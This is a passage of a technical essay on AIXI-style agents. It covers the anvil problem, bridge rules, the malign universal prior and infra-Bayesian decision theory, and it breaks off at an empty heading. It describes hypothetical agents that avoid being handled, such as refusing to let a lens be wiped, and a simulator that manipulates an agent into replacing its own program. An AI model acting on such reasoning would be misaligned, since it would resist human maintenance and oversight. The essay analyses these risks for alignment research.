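Joint AIXI's actions come from a process that is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so the usual guarantees for Bayesian learning do not apply. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions and the agent only has to predict what follows.

Wyeth and Hutter's negative result uses one of the simplest possible environments, which repeats the agent's last action back to it. They show that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's predictor, the joint mixture, never settles on this rule. Its probability for the correct next observation keeps dropping below some fixed level less than 1, and its probability for the whole run of correct observations shrinks to zero. The ordinary mixture's probability for that run stays above some fixed positive level, however long the run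 gets. One mixture *dominates* another if its probabilities never fall below some fixed positive fraction of the other's, so the joint mixture does not dominate the ordinary one. They conjecture that the ordinary mixture does not dominate the joint one either.

The joint mixture also has missing probability, and the positive result depends on removing it by dividing the probabilities of the possible next symbols by their sum. If green has 0.45 and red 0.05, they become 0.9 and 0.1. The agent's predictions then converge to the truth in every deterministic computable environment, whatever the actions, as long as the observations never end. For environments that involve chance, the question is open, and Wyeth and Hutter think a similar result unlikely. If Martin and colleagues are right about what the missing probability means, removing it also deletes the agent's estimate of its own risk of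 death.

Wyeth and Hutter mention another mixture, which first turns each joint hypothesis into an ordinary environment and then averages the results. Its weights depend only on how well each hypothesis predicts observations. This mixture dominates both the joint mixture and AIXI's mixture, so including hypotheses about actions need not make prediction worse.

The paper confirms part of the informal case against AIXI, because simply adding the agent's actions to what it predicts can prevent it from learning something trivial. But this happens only for specially chosen sequences of actions that no computer program could generate. Joint AIXI is not a computer program either, so it might produce such a sequence, but nobody has shown that it does, and Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether it behaves well when it picks its own actions. None of their theorems is about anvils, heat or edited code,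 so the original argument about damage remains informal.

The difficulty largely disappears if the agent's hypotheses include a true description of the agent. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) prove that such an agent's predictions of its own actions and observations converge to the truth. To meet this condition, they give the programs in the hypotheses access to an oracle, which supplies answers that no computer could work out.

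### Recomputing past choices

Wyeth argues that a careful redefinition of AIXI may solve the anvil problem in practice, as Fox mentions in *Anvil Problem*, an encyclopedia entry on the Alignment Forum. The argument came out of a disagreement with Hutter, who held that AIXI would not drop the anvil, since people who believed in immaterial souls mostly got along fine. The two eventually realised that they had different definitions in mind.

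AIXI is usually defined as the policy that does best in the mixture. This definition does not specify what AIXI does after an action it would never have chosen, which might occur if someone tampered with its computer. The natural extension is for AIXI to accept the action as part of the history and continue from there. Wyeth compares this to watching a clumsy friend play a video game and then taking over the controller. The friend's bad moves are not evidence about the rules of the game, and likewise an agent of this kind learns nothing from tampering.

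In Wyeth's alternative, the agent ignores the record of its actions. It works out from its past observations what it would have chosen at each step, and treats those choices as its past actions. Suppose an engineer holds a magnet to the robot's computer, making the robot pull the right lever when AIXI's calculation selects the left one. Under the natural extension, the history records that the agent chose right and its camera showed the arm going right, so nothing looks unusual. Under Wyeth's version, the history records that the agent chose left and the arm went right. If this happens whenever the magnet is near, the agent can learn that magnets reverse its choices.

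Wyeth proves that if the tampering follows a computable rule, the new version earns exactly as much reward as ordinary AIXI would in an environment with that rule built in. AIXI's hypotheses include such environments, which are the substitutes described earlier, in which something scrambles the levers and leaves the policy alone. After some harmless experiments on its computer, the agent should infer that an anvil would permanently interfere with its actions.

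The last step is informal, and it depends on engineers running the harmless experiments before the agent encounters something that could destroy it. The theorem also assumes that the agent can always recompute its past choices correctly. The recomputation starts from remembered observations, so it offers no protection if heat has corrupted them. A real machine would only approximate AIXI, and Wyeth has not been able to prove that such a machine would recognize the value of more computing power. Still, the proposal makes it much less plausible that every agent of AIXI's general type must be reckless with its own hardware.

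### Which assumption is to blame

The problems with the anvil, the hot memory and the switch all come from the Cartesian assumption that nothing in the environment can alter the policy π. Changing the other three assumptions would not solve them. If AIXI had hypotheses about particles, it could predict where every fragment of its processor would land and still plan what to do next. If its hypotheses specified which policy will run at the next step, it could represent the anvil like any other event, even if they were otherwise still about actions and observations.

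Soares's code-reading robot is different because the agent's code affects the world other than through its actions, which violates the assumption of a sharp boundary. Bensinger attributes most of the problem to the form of AIXI's hypotheses, which explain a stream of observations rather than describe a world that contains the agent. This form makes it harder for AIXI to learn from the destruction of other machines, but an agent with better hypotheses would still misjudge the anvil if it assumed its policy could not be changed.

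## Simplicity measured from the observer's point of view

The form of AIXI's hypotheses would cause trouble even if nothing could damage the agent, because it affects which hypotheses count as simple. Physicists call a theory simple when its basic equations, which describe particles or fields, are short. AIXI uses the Solomonoff prior, which measures simplicity by the length of a program that takes in the agent's actions and outputs its observations. The two measures can give very different results. As *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* points out, the laws of physics would be extremely complicated if written as equations for the colours at each point on a person's retina. An agent like AIXI therefore gives its own viewpoint a special status when it judges simplicity, which Kosoy calls Cartesian privilege.

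### Bridge rules

The laws of physics alone do not predict what any particular camera will show. Turning them into a Cartesian hypothesis requires a bridge rule, which translates physical states into the agent's observations and the agent's actions into physical changes. For a robot, the bridge rule must pick out one camera from everything in the universe, compute pixel values from the light that reaches its sensor, and convert motor commands into electric currents.

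Astronomy has a small-scale example. *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* (Hutter, 2009) compares two models of the planets as explanations of the astronomical tables available in 1600. The Earth-centred model describes what astronomers saw almost directly. The Sun-centred model has simpler orbits but needs a change of coordinates to turn them into positions in the sky. If both models fitted the tables perfectly, the Sun-centred model's total description would be shorter only if its simpler orbits saved more bits than the change of coordinates added.

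Hutter has a good argument for counting the complexity of the bridge rule as well as that of the physics. Writing the whole numbers in binary, one after another (1, 10, 11, 100 and so on), produces an endless string that contains every finite string. It therefore contains a complete record of our universe, if the universe is finite and can be encoded in bits. A very short program prints this string, which makes it an extremely simple "theory of everything". But nobody can predict anything with it without knowing where in the string to look, and specifying the place takes about as many bits as the record itself. Hutter therefore adds the length of the program that generates the universe to the length of the program that extracts the observer's data from it, and prefers the pair with the smallest total.

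Locating the observer, as a realistic bridge rule must, seems to take far fewer bits than specifying the laws of physics. Hutter guesses that a program for the known laws would take about 20,000 bytes, or 160,000 bits, and that the shortest version might need only a tenth of that. Picking out the Sun from all the stars that have ever existed takes about 75 bits, the Earth from eight planets 3 bits, and one person from seven billion 33 bits. The total is 111 bits, less than 1% of even the shorter estimate for the laws.

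Kosoy and Appel think that the bridge rule is probably longer than the laws of physics. They disagree with Hutter partly about what to include. His estimate of 111 bits excludes the observer's powers of perception, which he lists as a separate part of a complete theory. It also applies only if the program can already recognise a star, a planet and a person in the output of a particle simulation, which may require most of the code. Kosoy and Appel count the whole translation, in both directions. Nobody has written either program, so both estimates are guesses.

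Some people think the observer's viewpoint is the right place to start. *Law without law* (2017) takes the states of observers as basic and does not assume a world or any physical laws. Its single postulate is that Solomonoff induction correctly predicts what an observer will see next. The paper derives from this that observers will seem to live in a world with simple, computable, probabilistic laws. If the derivation is right, an observer-centred prior is at least compatible with finding simple physics. Kosoy and Appel's complaints, though, are mostly about strange hypotheses that fit everything the agent has seen so far as well as the true one does.

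### The cost of a long hypothesis

People usually adopt a simplicity prior because the world seems to follow simple laws. But a Cartesian agent's "world" includes the bridge rule and is therefore not simple, so this reason no longer supports the prior. Kosoy and Appel take this as a sign that the agent is making poor use of Occam's razor and will need more data than it should. They observe that a bridge rule for a clump of dust in outer space is about as hard to specify as one for a robot's computer. Before seeing any data, the agent therefore considers itself about as likely to be the dust as the robot.

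*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* also presents the main objection to this complaint, which is that the bridge rule adds only a fixed number of bits and Solomonoff induction soon learns it. In the simplest case, the true environment is deterministic and its shortest program has L bits. That program starts with a weight of 2^(−L) and keeps all of it, because it never predicts wrongly. The agent makes a mistake when it assigns a probability of less than one half to what happens next. Each mistake removes more than half of the remaining total weight. This total starts at no more than 1 and can never fall below 2^(−L), so the agent makes at most L mistakes, however long it lives.

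By this calculation, a 10,000-bit bridge rule raises the limit on mistakes by 10,000. That is very little for a robot with a million-pixel camera, since each frame tests a million predictions.

The objection concerns only prediction, but an agent also has to choose what to do. Kosoy and Appel illustrate the difference with a password game, and *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives the details. The agent sits at a terminal with two keys, 0 and 1, and has to enter a secret password of n digits. If the password is right, the terminal logs the agent in, and the agent earns a point for every step it stays logged in. If the password is wrong, the terminal clears the entry and the agent starts again. The game has no traps, because the agent can always try again.

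With 20 binary digits there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible passwords. On average the agent has to try about half of them, which takes roughly ten million key presses. Each extra digit doubles the number of passwords but adds only one bit to the description of the environment. For n digits, the learning time therefore grows at least in proportion to 2ⁿ, while the description length grows in proportion to n. The limit on mistakes still holds, because an agent that expects each attempt to fail is right about half a million times in a row, but it receives no reward during those attempts.

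Kosoy uses the game to rule out a regret bound one might have hoped for, which would grow only as a fixed power of the description length, a fixed power of the diameter and a power less than one of the run length. In the password game, the diameter is only about 2n. But in a run of 2ⁿ steps, the agent has time to try only about one in n of the passwords, so it will probably lose almost every point it could have earned. For large n, that loss is far more than the bound allows. The bound by Auer and colleagues for Markov decision processes still holds because it includes the number of states, which is about 2ⁿ here.

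The game proves that a few bits can take an extremely long time to learn, but it is much weaker evidence that the bits of a bridge rule do. A camera gives the agent information at every step, whereas the terminal reveals almost nothing until the whole password is right. A physicalist agent would also have to guess the password. Kosoy's survey attributes the problem to the usual form of the guarantee rather than to the agent, as it does with traps.

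Other regret bounds also get worse as the description gets longer, but more slowly. For bandit problems, in which an agent chooses among levers with unknown payoffs, Russo and Van Roy proved a regret bound that grows as the square root of the prior's entropy, which measures how much the agent has to learn. Quadrupling the entropy doubles the bound. Since the bound also grows as the square root of the run length, the agent then needs a run four times as long to bring the bound on its average loss per step back to the same level.

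Longer descriptions may slow learning much more for an agent with limited computing power. Ten more bits of description allow up to 1,024 times as many candidate hypotheses, and a practical algorithm has to find the good ones. Still, Kosoy and Appel had not proved better regret bounds for their own theory when they published it. Slow learning is the least supported of their objections to Cartesian privilege.

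### A towel over the camera

A more convincing complaint is that a Cartesian agent takes some absurd hypotheses seriously. Suppose someone throws a towel over a robot's camera, and every pixel turns black for the first time. One hypothesis consists of ordinary physics and a bridge rule. Another is identical, except that the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of the electromagnetic force, doubles as soon as all the pixels are black. Until the towel lands, both hypotheses fit the robot's observations equally well.

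A scientist would dismiss the second hypothesis, because nothing in physics would make one camera an exception. For the robot, though, the exception adds only a few bits, because the program has to compute the pixels anyway and can refer to them directly. Suppose, for illustration, that it adds 20 bits. The hypothesis then starts with 2⁻²⁰ times the weight of ordinary physics, or about one millionth. A purely physical description has no pixels to refer to, so the exception would have to single out this camera among all the matter in the universe and define "black" by the states of its particles. If that takes, say, 10,000 bits, the relative weight is 2^(−10,000), or about 5 × 10^(−3,011).

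In the AXRP interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Filan remarks that the constant could even become a simpler number. That would make the exception shorter still.

Each such exception has a weight of only about one in a million, but the agent has many to consider. A black screen might change any constant of nature, or set all later rewards to zero. A thousand exceptions of 20 bits each have a combined weight of about one in a thousand. If they all predict disaster, an agent with a lot to lose has good reason to keep the camera uncovered, and might refuse to let anyone wipe the lens with a cloth. A similar chance of halting gave it reason to avoid experiments with anvils.

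Some wariness would be reasonable, since a camera that goes black may be broken. But as with the anvil and the toaster, the real danger and the absurd one take about the same number of bits to describe, so the prior alone barely distinguishes a fault in one device from a change in the laws of nature.

Experience can rule out only some of these hypotheses. If the camera goes dark once and physics carries on as usual, this refutes every hypothesis in which the first black screen changes something visible. Hypotheses in which the exception comes with the second black screen, a black screen that lasts an hour, or an entirely white screen remain possible, though each takes a few more bits to describe. The agent could test them one by one, but it has the least reason to run a test when the predicted consequence is terrible, so it may take longest to rule out the hypotheses it fears most.

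### Theories of one's own origin

People often count it in a theory's favour that it explains why they exist. Evolution does this, and it also helps them make useful predictions, such as that heavy use of antibiotics will produce resistant bacteria. Kosoy and Appel argue that a Cartesian agent cannot reason this way, because it takes its own existence as given and so has nothing to explain. In the interview with Filan, Kosoy goes further, calling such agents "ontologically incapable" of this kind of reasoning.

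Suppose a robot is considering two theories of where it came from, with equally long descriptions. The chance that a robot like this one would come to exist was 1 in 2 if a factory built it, and 1 in 2,000 if scrap metal accidentally fell together in the right way. Both theories make the same predictions about what such a robot would have seen so far. Someone who treats the robot's existence as evidence multiplies the odds in favour of the factory by 1,000. In the Cartesian framework, a hypothesis gives the probability of each observation for an agent that already exists. Since the two theories give the same probabilities, the odds stay even. The difference could matter later, for instance when the robot has to decide whether to rely on a supply of spare parts.

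The complaint is sound but somewhat overstated. AIXI's hypotheses include programs that simulate a whole world and read the agent's observations from a camera in it. Such a world can have a past, with fossils and factories, and a theory of that past gains weight if it predicts what the agent sees. The theory of evolution would gain weight this way. But the agent doesn't count its own existence as a separate piece of evidence.

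A Cartesian prior could include part of that evidence. A program could simulate the accident theory and output nothing if no robot appears, which would happen 1,999 times in 2,000. The robot's first observation would count heavily against that program. But another program could repeat the simulation until a robot appears. If that instruction takes 5 bits, the accident theory loses a factor of only 2⁵ = 32 instead of 1,000. A short extra instruction limits the penalty however improbable a theory makes the agent.

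### Hypotheses in which the agent is simulated

The strangest of the four complaints goes back to a 2016 blog post by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* lists several later posts that debate it. The complaint starts from the fact that the Solomonoff prior covers every computable universe, including universes whose inhabitants run simulations.

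Kosoy and Appel give the name Kappa to the agent that uses the prior, and Mu to the simulator, who lives in another universe. To influence what Kappa does, Mu simulates Kappa's surroundings and records the observations that Kappa would receive. It stores this record somewhere that is easy to describe in terms of Mu's own physics. In the interview, Kosoy suggests something like the spins of electrons. A program that runs Mu's universe and reads off the record will predict Kappa's observations correctly, so it is one of Kappa's hypotheses, and nothing Kappa has seen counts against it.

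Both hypotheses fit the data, so the choice between them depends on their lengths. The ordinary hypothesis consists of the physics of Kappa's universe and a bridge rule that finds Kappa's camera in it. The simulation hypothesis consists of the physics of Mu's universe, a short rule for reading the record, and a specification of which universe and which agent the record is about. That specification is shorter because Mu simulates only agents worth influencing, while an ordinary bridge rule has to single out Kappa from everything in the universe, including dust clouds. If there are a million agents worth influencing, 20 bits are enough to pick out one.

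Some invented figures show how the sum might come out:

| Part of the hypothesis | Ordinary | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Specifying the physics of Kappa's universe | 16,000 bits | 16,000 bits |
| Finding and reading Kappa's camera | 10,000 bits | none |
| Physics of Mu's universe | none | 8,000 bits |
| Reading Mu's record | none | 1,880 bits |
| Picking Kappa from Mu's list | none | 20 bits |
| Total | 26,000 bits | 25,900 bits |

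The simulation hypothesis is 100 bits shorter, the difference Kosoy uses as an example in the interview. It therefore starts out 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) times as probable, and Kappa is practically certain that it is in a simulation. If the ordinary bridge rule took only 111 bits, Hutter's estimate for specifying a location, the ordinary hypothesis would be far more probable unless Mu's universe had extraordinarily simple laws. So the dispute over the length of bridge rules matters much more here than it does for slow learning.

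Kappa's mistaken belief does no harm as long as the two hypotheses make the same predictions. But Mu controls the simulation and can make it depart from reality whenever it chooses. For example, Mu might make the simulated future wonderful if Kappa replaces its own program with one that Mu prefers, and horrible if it does not. Kappa then makes the replacement. Its next observation may refute the simulation hypothesis, but the program that could have learned from this has already been replaced.

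Filan describes a variant in which Kappa never refutes the simulation hypothesis. The hypothesis predicts disaster if Kappa ever departs from a certain policy, so Kappa always follows the policy and never finds out that the prediction is false. This is Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior again, but their construction requires someone to choose a peculiar universal machine, whereas here the problem could arise on an ordinary one.

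The objection that a bridge rule adds only a fixed number of bits is weakest against this argument. Suppose the simulation hypothesis is 500 bits (about 63 bytes) shorter than the true one. This difference adds at most 500 to the limit on mistakes, but it also makes the false hypothesis 2⁵⁰⁰ (about 10¹⁵⁰) times as probable at the start, and even one mistake can be too many if it is irreversible. The agent also cannot count on data to correct this in time. Once it has discarded the hypotheses that predict badly, the remaining ones agree about almost everything, and observations that separate them may be rare.

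A more cautious agent might act only when all its plausible hypotheses agree. To be safe from Mu, it would have to count as plausible any hypothesis with at least 10⁻¹⁵⁰ times the weight of the leading one. So many hypotheses would pass this test that they would hardly ever agree, and the agent would hardly ever act.

There are serious doubts about whether the argument reaches this point. Kosoy and Appel acknowledge that Kappa has to predict Mu's motives in some detail to tell what the simulation hypothesis implies. They think an agent could do this if it understood well enough what other universes are likely to contain.

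Another doubt is whether Mu could carry out its plan. Mu lives in a computable universe, where nobody can compute the Solomonoff prior. In the discussion of *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, a sceptic argues that the plan works only if understanding the prior well enough to control it takes less computing power than using it does. Another participant replies that such gaps are very common, because almost any problem can be solved both efficiently and inefficiently. That seems right in general, since people can prove things about AIXI without being able to run it. But Mu needs to know a good deal about one particular agent's situation, and it doesn't follow from the general point that it could.

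An obvious repair would be to give less weight to the complexity of bridge rules, so that Mu's short cut brings no advantage. But Hutter's endless string of binary numbers shows the risk of giving it too little. If that complexity had no weight, the best hypothesis would be a trivial program that prints everything, with a bridge rule that contains all the information. The weight would have to be low enough to rule out Mu and high enough to rule out the string.

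Kosoy also describes the simulation problem as a failure of agreement. By Aumann's agreement theorem, people who start from the same prior cannot disagree once their conclusions are common knowledge. Kappa and its programmers look at the same world, but a Cartesian agent's prior is about its own observations, so they do not share a prior and the theorem does not apply. Kappa can be sure it is in a simulation while its programmers have no reason to think so. Kosoy conjectures that physicalist agents in the same universe would satisfy a theorem like Aumann's.

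A Cartesian agent might also escape some of these problems on its own, by discovering a physicalist hypothesis among the ones it already has. Such a hypothesis describes the world from outside and locates the agent wherever its program runs, so it has to contain that program. This is impossible for AIXI, which is uncomputable and so can't be described by any finite program. Kosoy thinks it might be possible for an agent with access to a computer that can run a short version of the agent's own code. In Kosoy's toy example, the agent is AIXI and its computer can solve the halting problem, which no real computer can do. Kosoy still sees advantages in an agent that is physicalist from the start, and adds that any analysis of a Cartesian agent should allow for the possibility that the agent will end up with physicalist beliefs.

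## Sets of probabilities for a world too large to model

The regret bounds for Cartesian agents assume that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses, which learning theorists call realizability. In the nonrealizable case, every hypothesis is wrong somewhere. Kosoy and Appel developed infra-Bayesianism to handle this case, and it is the first component of their physicalist theory. But they designed it for Cartesian agents, so its hypotheses are still about actions and observations.

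### Why the truth is missing

Suppose an agent compares 1,000 hypotheses at every step, and each takes one second to run. The agent needs at least 1,000 seconds per step. A hypothesis that described the whole world exactly would have to compute the agent's next action, which also takes at least 1,000 seconds, so it can't be one of the hypotheses the agent compares. Faster hardware doesn't help, because it speeds up the hypotheses and the agent equally. The agent may store its own source code, which can be short, but it can't run that code to the end inside each of its predictions.

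In a 2021 interview on AXRP, Kosoy adds that a perfect prediction of one's own behaviour can defeat itself, since an agent that learns of the prediction may do the opposite. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, uses "irreflexivity" for the general limit that an agent cannot specify a hypothesis more computationally complex than itself. Even an agent sealed off from its environment would face this limit if the environment contained a bigger computer.

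A reader of Gelb's post objected that a learner can sometimes find out which hypothesis is true without running it. Suppose two hypotheses disagree about a function that assigns a number to every network of points and lines. Under one, the number is the size of the largest group of points that are all joined to each other. Under the other, it is the size of the largest group in which no two points are joined. Both numbers are very hard to compute for large networks, but a single test on a fully joined network of n points shows which hypothesis is true, because the answer is n under the first and 1 under the second. The reply was that such cases are contrived, and that nobody could write down a learnable class of hypotheses that includes an exact description of the universe. Even in this example, the learner knows which function is right but still can't compute the function's value for most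 networks, and it may need those values to act well.

A prior has a grain of truth if it gives the true environment a probability above zero, however small. Blackwell and Dubins proved that the predictions of a Bayesian agent with such a prior converge to the truth along the path its policy takes. Two agents that model each other can't normally both have one. If Alice's hypotheses include an exact model of Bob, and Bob's include an exact model of Alice, then Alice's hypotheses contain an exact model of Alice. A powerful agent can have a weaker one among its hypotheses, but not the other way round. (Reflective oracles, an imaginary device from MIRI, avoid this problem for agents that agree on the same oracle in advance.)

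### A misspecified prior at work

A Bayesian agent whose prior lacks a grain of truth may still do tolerably well, or it may repeat the same mistake forever. Gelb illustrates both outcomes with Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the probability of heads as (h + 1)/(n + 2) after h heads in n flips. This is the correct Bayesian estimate for a coin with a fixed bias if every bias is equally likely at the start.

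If the flips instead alternate between heads and tails, the estimate settles at one half. The agent misses the pattern, but one half is the best approximation its hypotheses allow. Now suppose that the runs double in length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. The estimate never settles:

| Flips so far | Heads so far | Estimated probability of heads | Next run |
|---|---|---|---|
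| 7 | 5 | 0.67 | 8 tails |
| 15 | 5 | 0.35 | 16 heads |
| 31 | 21 | 0.67 | 32 tails |
| 63 | 21 | 0.34 | 64 heads |

At the end of each run, the agent gives a probability of about two thirds to the same outcome again, and the next flip comes up the other way. It favours the wrong side for the first 11 flips of the run of 32, and for the first 21 flips of the run of 64. Guessing that each flip will match the last would produce one mistake per run. More data does not help the agent, because all its hypotheses treat the flips as independent.

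Adding doubling runs to the prior would still leave out some other pattern. Kosoy instead allows hypotheses that describe part of the world and leave the rest open. On AXRP, Kosoy gives the example of an endless string of bits in which every even-numbered bit is zero and the odd-numbered bits may be anything, even a sequence no computer could generate. A single probability distribution can't express this hypothesis because it would also make predictions about the odd bits, but the set of all distributions that give probability 1 to "the even bits are zero" expresses it exactly.

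### Credal sets and the worst-case rule

A credal set is a closed, convex set of probability distributions. "Closed" means that it includes its boundary, and "convex" means that it contains every weighted average of any two distributions in it. For an event that either happens or doesn't, a credal set is an interval of probabilities. The idea is decades older than infra-Bayesianism and belongs to a field called imprecise probability.

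An agent with a credal set C can't maximise expected utility, because each distribution in C gives a different expectation. The usual rule is to judge each policy by its worst expectation and choose the policy for which this is best. In terms of loss, the agent picks the policy π that minimises

max E_P[loss of π], where P runs over C.

Suppose that the probability of rain is somewhere between 0.1 and 0.4. An agent loses 0.3 by carrying an umbrella and 1 by getting wet. If it takes the midpoint, 0.25, it expects to lose 0.25 without the umbrella and 0.3 with it, so it leaves the umbrella at home. Under the worst-case rule, the expected loss without the umbrella is 0.4, so the agent takes it. Because the rule uses the worst expected loss rather than the worst possible outcome, the agent would leave the umbrella at home if the interval ran only from 0.1 to 0.2, even though it might still rain.

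There is some evidence that people reason this way, though that does not prove that they should. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) uses Daniel Ellsberg's experiment with two urns. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. People will usually pay more for a $100 bet on the first urn than on the second, whichever colour they bet on. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn explains this, because the values of the bets on red and on black would have to add up to $100. An interval from 0.4 to 0.6 makes each bet worth $40 in the worst case.

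The mathematics is the same as for a game against an opponent who picks the worst distribution for the agent, but Kosoy describes this opponent as only a representation of aversion to risk that nobody can quantify. As in such games, choosing at random can help. If exactly one of two levers gives a reward of 1 and the agent has no idea which, pulling either lever guarantees nothing, while tossing a coin to choose between them guarantees an expected reward of 0.5.

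Gelb uses a betting game to argue for sets of probability distributions rather than single ones. Omega, a powerful predictor, has two yes-or-no questions, each with an even chance that the answer is yes. Omega asks one of them, and the other player may decline to bet or bet on the answer, winning $1.10 if right and losing $1 if wrong. Bob, a Bayesian, must give either "yes" or "no" a probability of at least one half, so he expects to gain at least 5 cents and always bets. But Omega can predict both the answers and Bob's bets. Bob would be right about both questions only a quarter of the time, so Omega can ask him one he will get wrong the other three quarters of the time. His actual expected return is 0.25 × $1.10 − 0.75 × $1, a loss of 47.5 cents per round.

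Bob could avoid this only by supposing that his bet affects the answer. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, still gives the answers even chances but makes no assumption about how Omega chooses. Every way of betting then has a negative worst case, while declining is worth zero, so she declines.

### Contributions and ultracontributions

The physicalist theory uses a slightly more general object called a contribution, which gives each outcome a nonnegative number, with the numbers adding up to at most 1. For example, a contribution might give 0.3 to rain and 0.5 to dry weather. The missing 0.2 adds nothing to the expected loss, so it works like a chance of an outcome with no loss. Since losses are never negative, this is the best possible result, whereas for AIXI with rewards between 0 and 1, missing probability was the worst.

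An ultracontribution is a closed, convex set of contributions that is closed downwards, meaning that if it contains a contribution, it contains every smaller one. *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* uses this name, while *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, a later post in the series that begins with Gelb's, uses "supracontribution". The expected loss is the maximum over the set. Shrinking a contribution never increases its expected loss, so adding all the smaller ones does not affect any decision. Adding them is useful because two sets that differed only in such contributions become the same set.

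### Newcomb's problem

The theory can use missing probability to represent an environment that predicts the agent's policy. In Newcomb's problem, an agent may take an opaque box alone or also take a transparent box holding $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. Causal decision theory counts only what an action causes, so it recommends taking both boxes, since their contents are already fixed. But when the prediction is correct, an agent that takes both gets $1,000 instead of the $1,000,000 it would have received by being an agent that takes only the opaque box.

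Let the loss be the number of thousands of dollars by which the agent falls short of the largest possible prize, $1,001,000:

| | One box predicted | Two boxes predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | 1 | 1,001 |
| Agent takes both boxes | 0 | 1,000 |

An ordinary Cartesian hypothesis only gives probabilities for observations after actions, so it can't include the statement "the predictor is right about my policy". If the agent just leaves the prediction open, it still takes both boxes, because its worst-case loss is 1,001 for taking one box and 1,000 for taking both.

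The solution is to assign a total probability of zero to every case in which the prediction is wrong. These cases then have no loss, so they can never be the worst. The remaining losses are 1 for taking one box and 1,000 for taking both, so the agent takes one.

On AXRP, Kosoy describes an earlier version of this device, in which a wrong prediction sends the agent to a state of infinite utility. This is consistent with everything the agent will ever observe, because the predictor is never wrong. Kosoy and Appel later found that they could replace the infinite reward with an empty set of distributions, which represents an impossible event. Kosoy says that if an agent plays such a game repeatedly and has a suitable hypothesis in its prior, it converges to the policy that is best when the predictor is right.

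Predictors also cause problems for updating. In counterfactual mugging, Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for $100, and on tails it pays $1,000,000 if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of $500,000 − $50 = $499,950. But after the coin lands heads, an agent that applies Bayes' rule to each distribution in its set refuses to pay, because its only options are now losing $100 and losing nothing.

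To prevent this, Kosoy and Appel attach two numbers to each distribution: a scale for the probability of the observed branch, and an offset for the value of the branches that did not occur. After heads, the scale is 0.5. The offset is $500,000 if Omega predicted that the agent would pay and $0 if it predicted a refusal. Paying is worth 0.5 × (−$100) + $500,000 = $499,950 if Omega predicted it, and infinitely much if Omega was wrong. Refusing is worth $0 if Omega predicted it, and infinitely much if Omega was wrong. The worst case is $499,950 for paying and $0 for refusing, so the agent sticks to its plan and pays.

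The method fails in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent and whether the million is there depends on what the agent would do on seeing it. Even if the agent would take only the box with the million, Omega could wrongly predict that the agent would take both, and leave that box empty. The agent then never sees the million, so nothing exposes the mistake, and the worst case includes it. To avoid this, Kosoy and Appel require pseudocausality, which means that an outcome may not depend on what the agent would do in a situation that has probability zero. A little noise satisfies this condition, because if the box is sometimes full whatever the prediction, a wrong prediction has some chance of being exposed. Kosoy calls adding noise a little hacky, and thinks the condition may be a reasonable test of which problems are fair.

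### Regret bounds

A good rule for choosing under uncertainty is not yet a theory of learning. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, study an agent that plays T rounds. A hypothesis M assigns to each action a a credal set M(a) of distributions over observations, and rewards run from 0 to 1. The best guaranteed reward per round is

v(M) = max over a of the minimum of E_P[reward], where P runs over M(a).

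The regret is T · v(M) minus the agent's expected total reward in the worst environment consistent with M. The environment may use a different distribution from the set in each round, and that distribution may depend on everything the agent has done.

The agent is therefore compared with one that knew M, not with one that knew what would happen. In the umbrella example, an agent that knew M loses 0.3 a day, while one that knew the true chance of rain was 0.1 would lose only 0.1. A stricter standard, the best fixed policy in hindsight, cannot be met in general. Appel and Kosoy cite a proof that for some environments, regret measured against that policy grows exponentially with the length of an episode.

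A hypothesis is true if the environment stays within its limits, so several can be true at once. An agent with low regret for all its hypotheses earns, on average, at least about as much as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees. The theory thus handles nonrealizability by requiring the agent to have only a true and useful constraint on the world, not an exact description of it. The hypothesis that anything can happen is always true but guarantees nothing useful, so the agent's success still depends on whether its prior includes a true hypothesis that guarantees more.

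The earliest of these results are for bandit problems, where nothing carries over from one round to the next. Kosoy gives the example of a computer that sets a city's traffic lights each day. Residents make some fixed average number of leisure trips, but whether they go to the beach or the cinema varies with the weather, the films and the lights themselves. Standard bandit theory doesn't apply because the split follows no fixed distribution. Nor do theories of hostile environments, since a tiny change to the lights might suddenly redirect everyone. Kosoy's algorithm learns the stable part and plans for the worst case in everything else. Its regret grows as the square root of the number of rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors.

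Appel and Kosoy improve this bound. The old one grew with the square of the number of dimensions of the hypothesis class, and the new one grows only in proportion to it. They also treat environments with states, in episodes of H steps. With S states, A actions and T episodes, the regret is at most of the order of

H · √(S³ · A · T),

again leaving out logarithms. The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). To halve the bound on the average regret per episode, the agent now needs four times as many episodes, where the earlier bound required eight times as many.

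Their method for estimating the environment resembles a betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor, who bets against the market's odds when they fall outside that hypothesis's credal set. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If a hypothesis is true and the odds keep falling outside its credal set, its bettor reliably makes money, but this can't go on for long because no bettor can hold more than the total wealth. With N hypotheses, the total error relative to any true hypothesis therefore stays below ln(2N/δ) with probability 1 − δ, where the error in each round is a squared distance between distributions. For 1,000 hypotheses and δ = 0.01, the limit is about 12, no matter how many rounds there are. Another bettor profits whenever the market overestimates the reward, which keeps the estimates from becoming too optimistic.

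This algorithm is not computationally efficient, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether an efficient one can achieve regret of order √T in environments with states. That is a gap in a theory premised on agents having limited computing power. The bounds also cover only repeated rounds or episodes, where the agent always gets another try, so they don't address traps.

### The 2026 experiments

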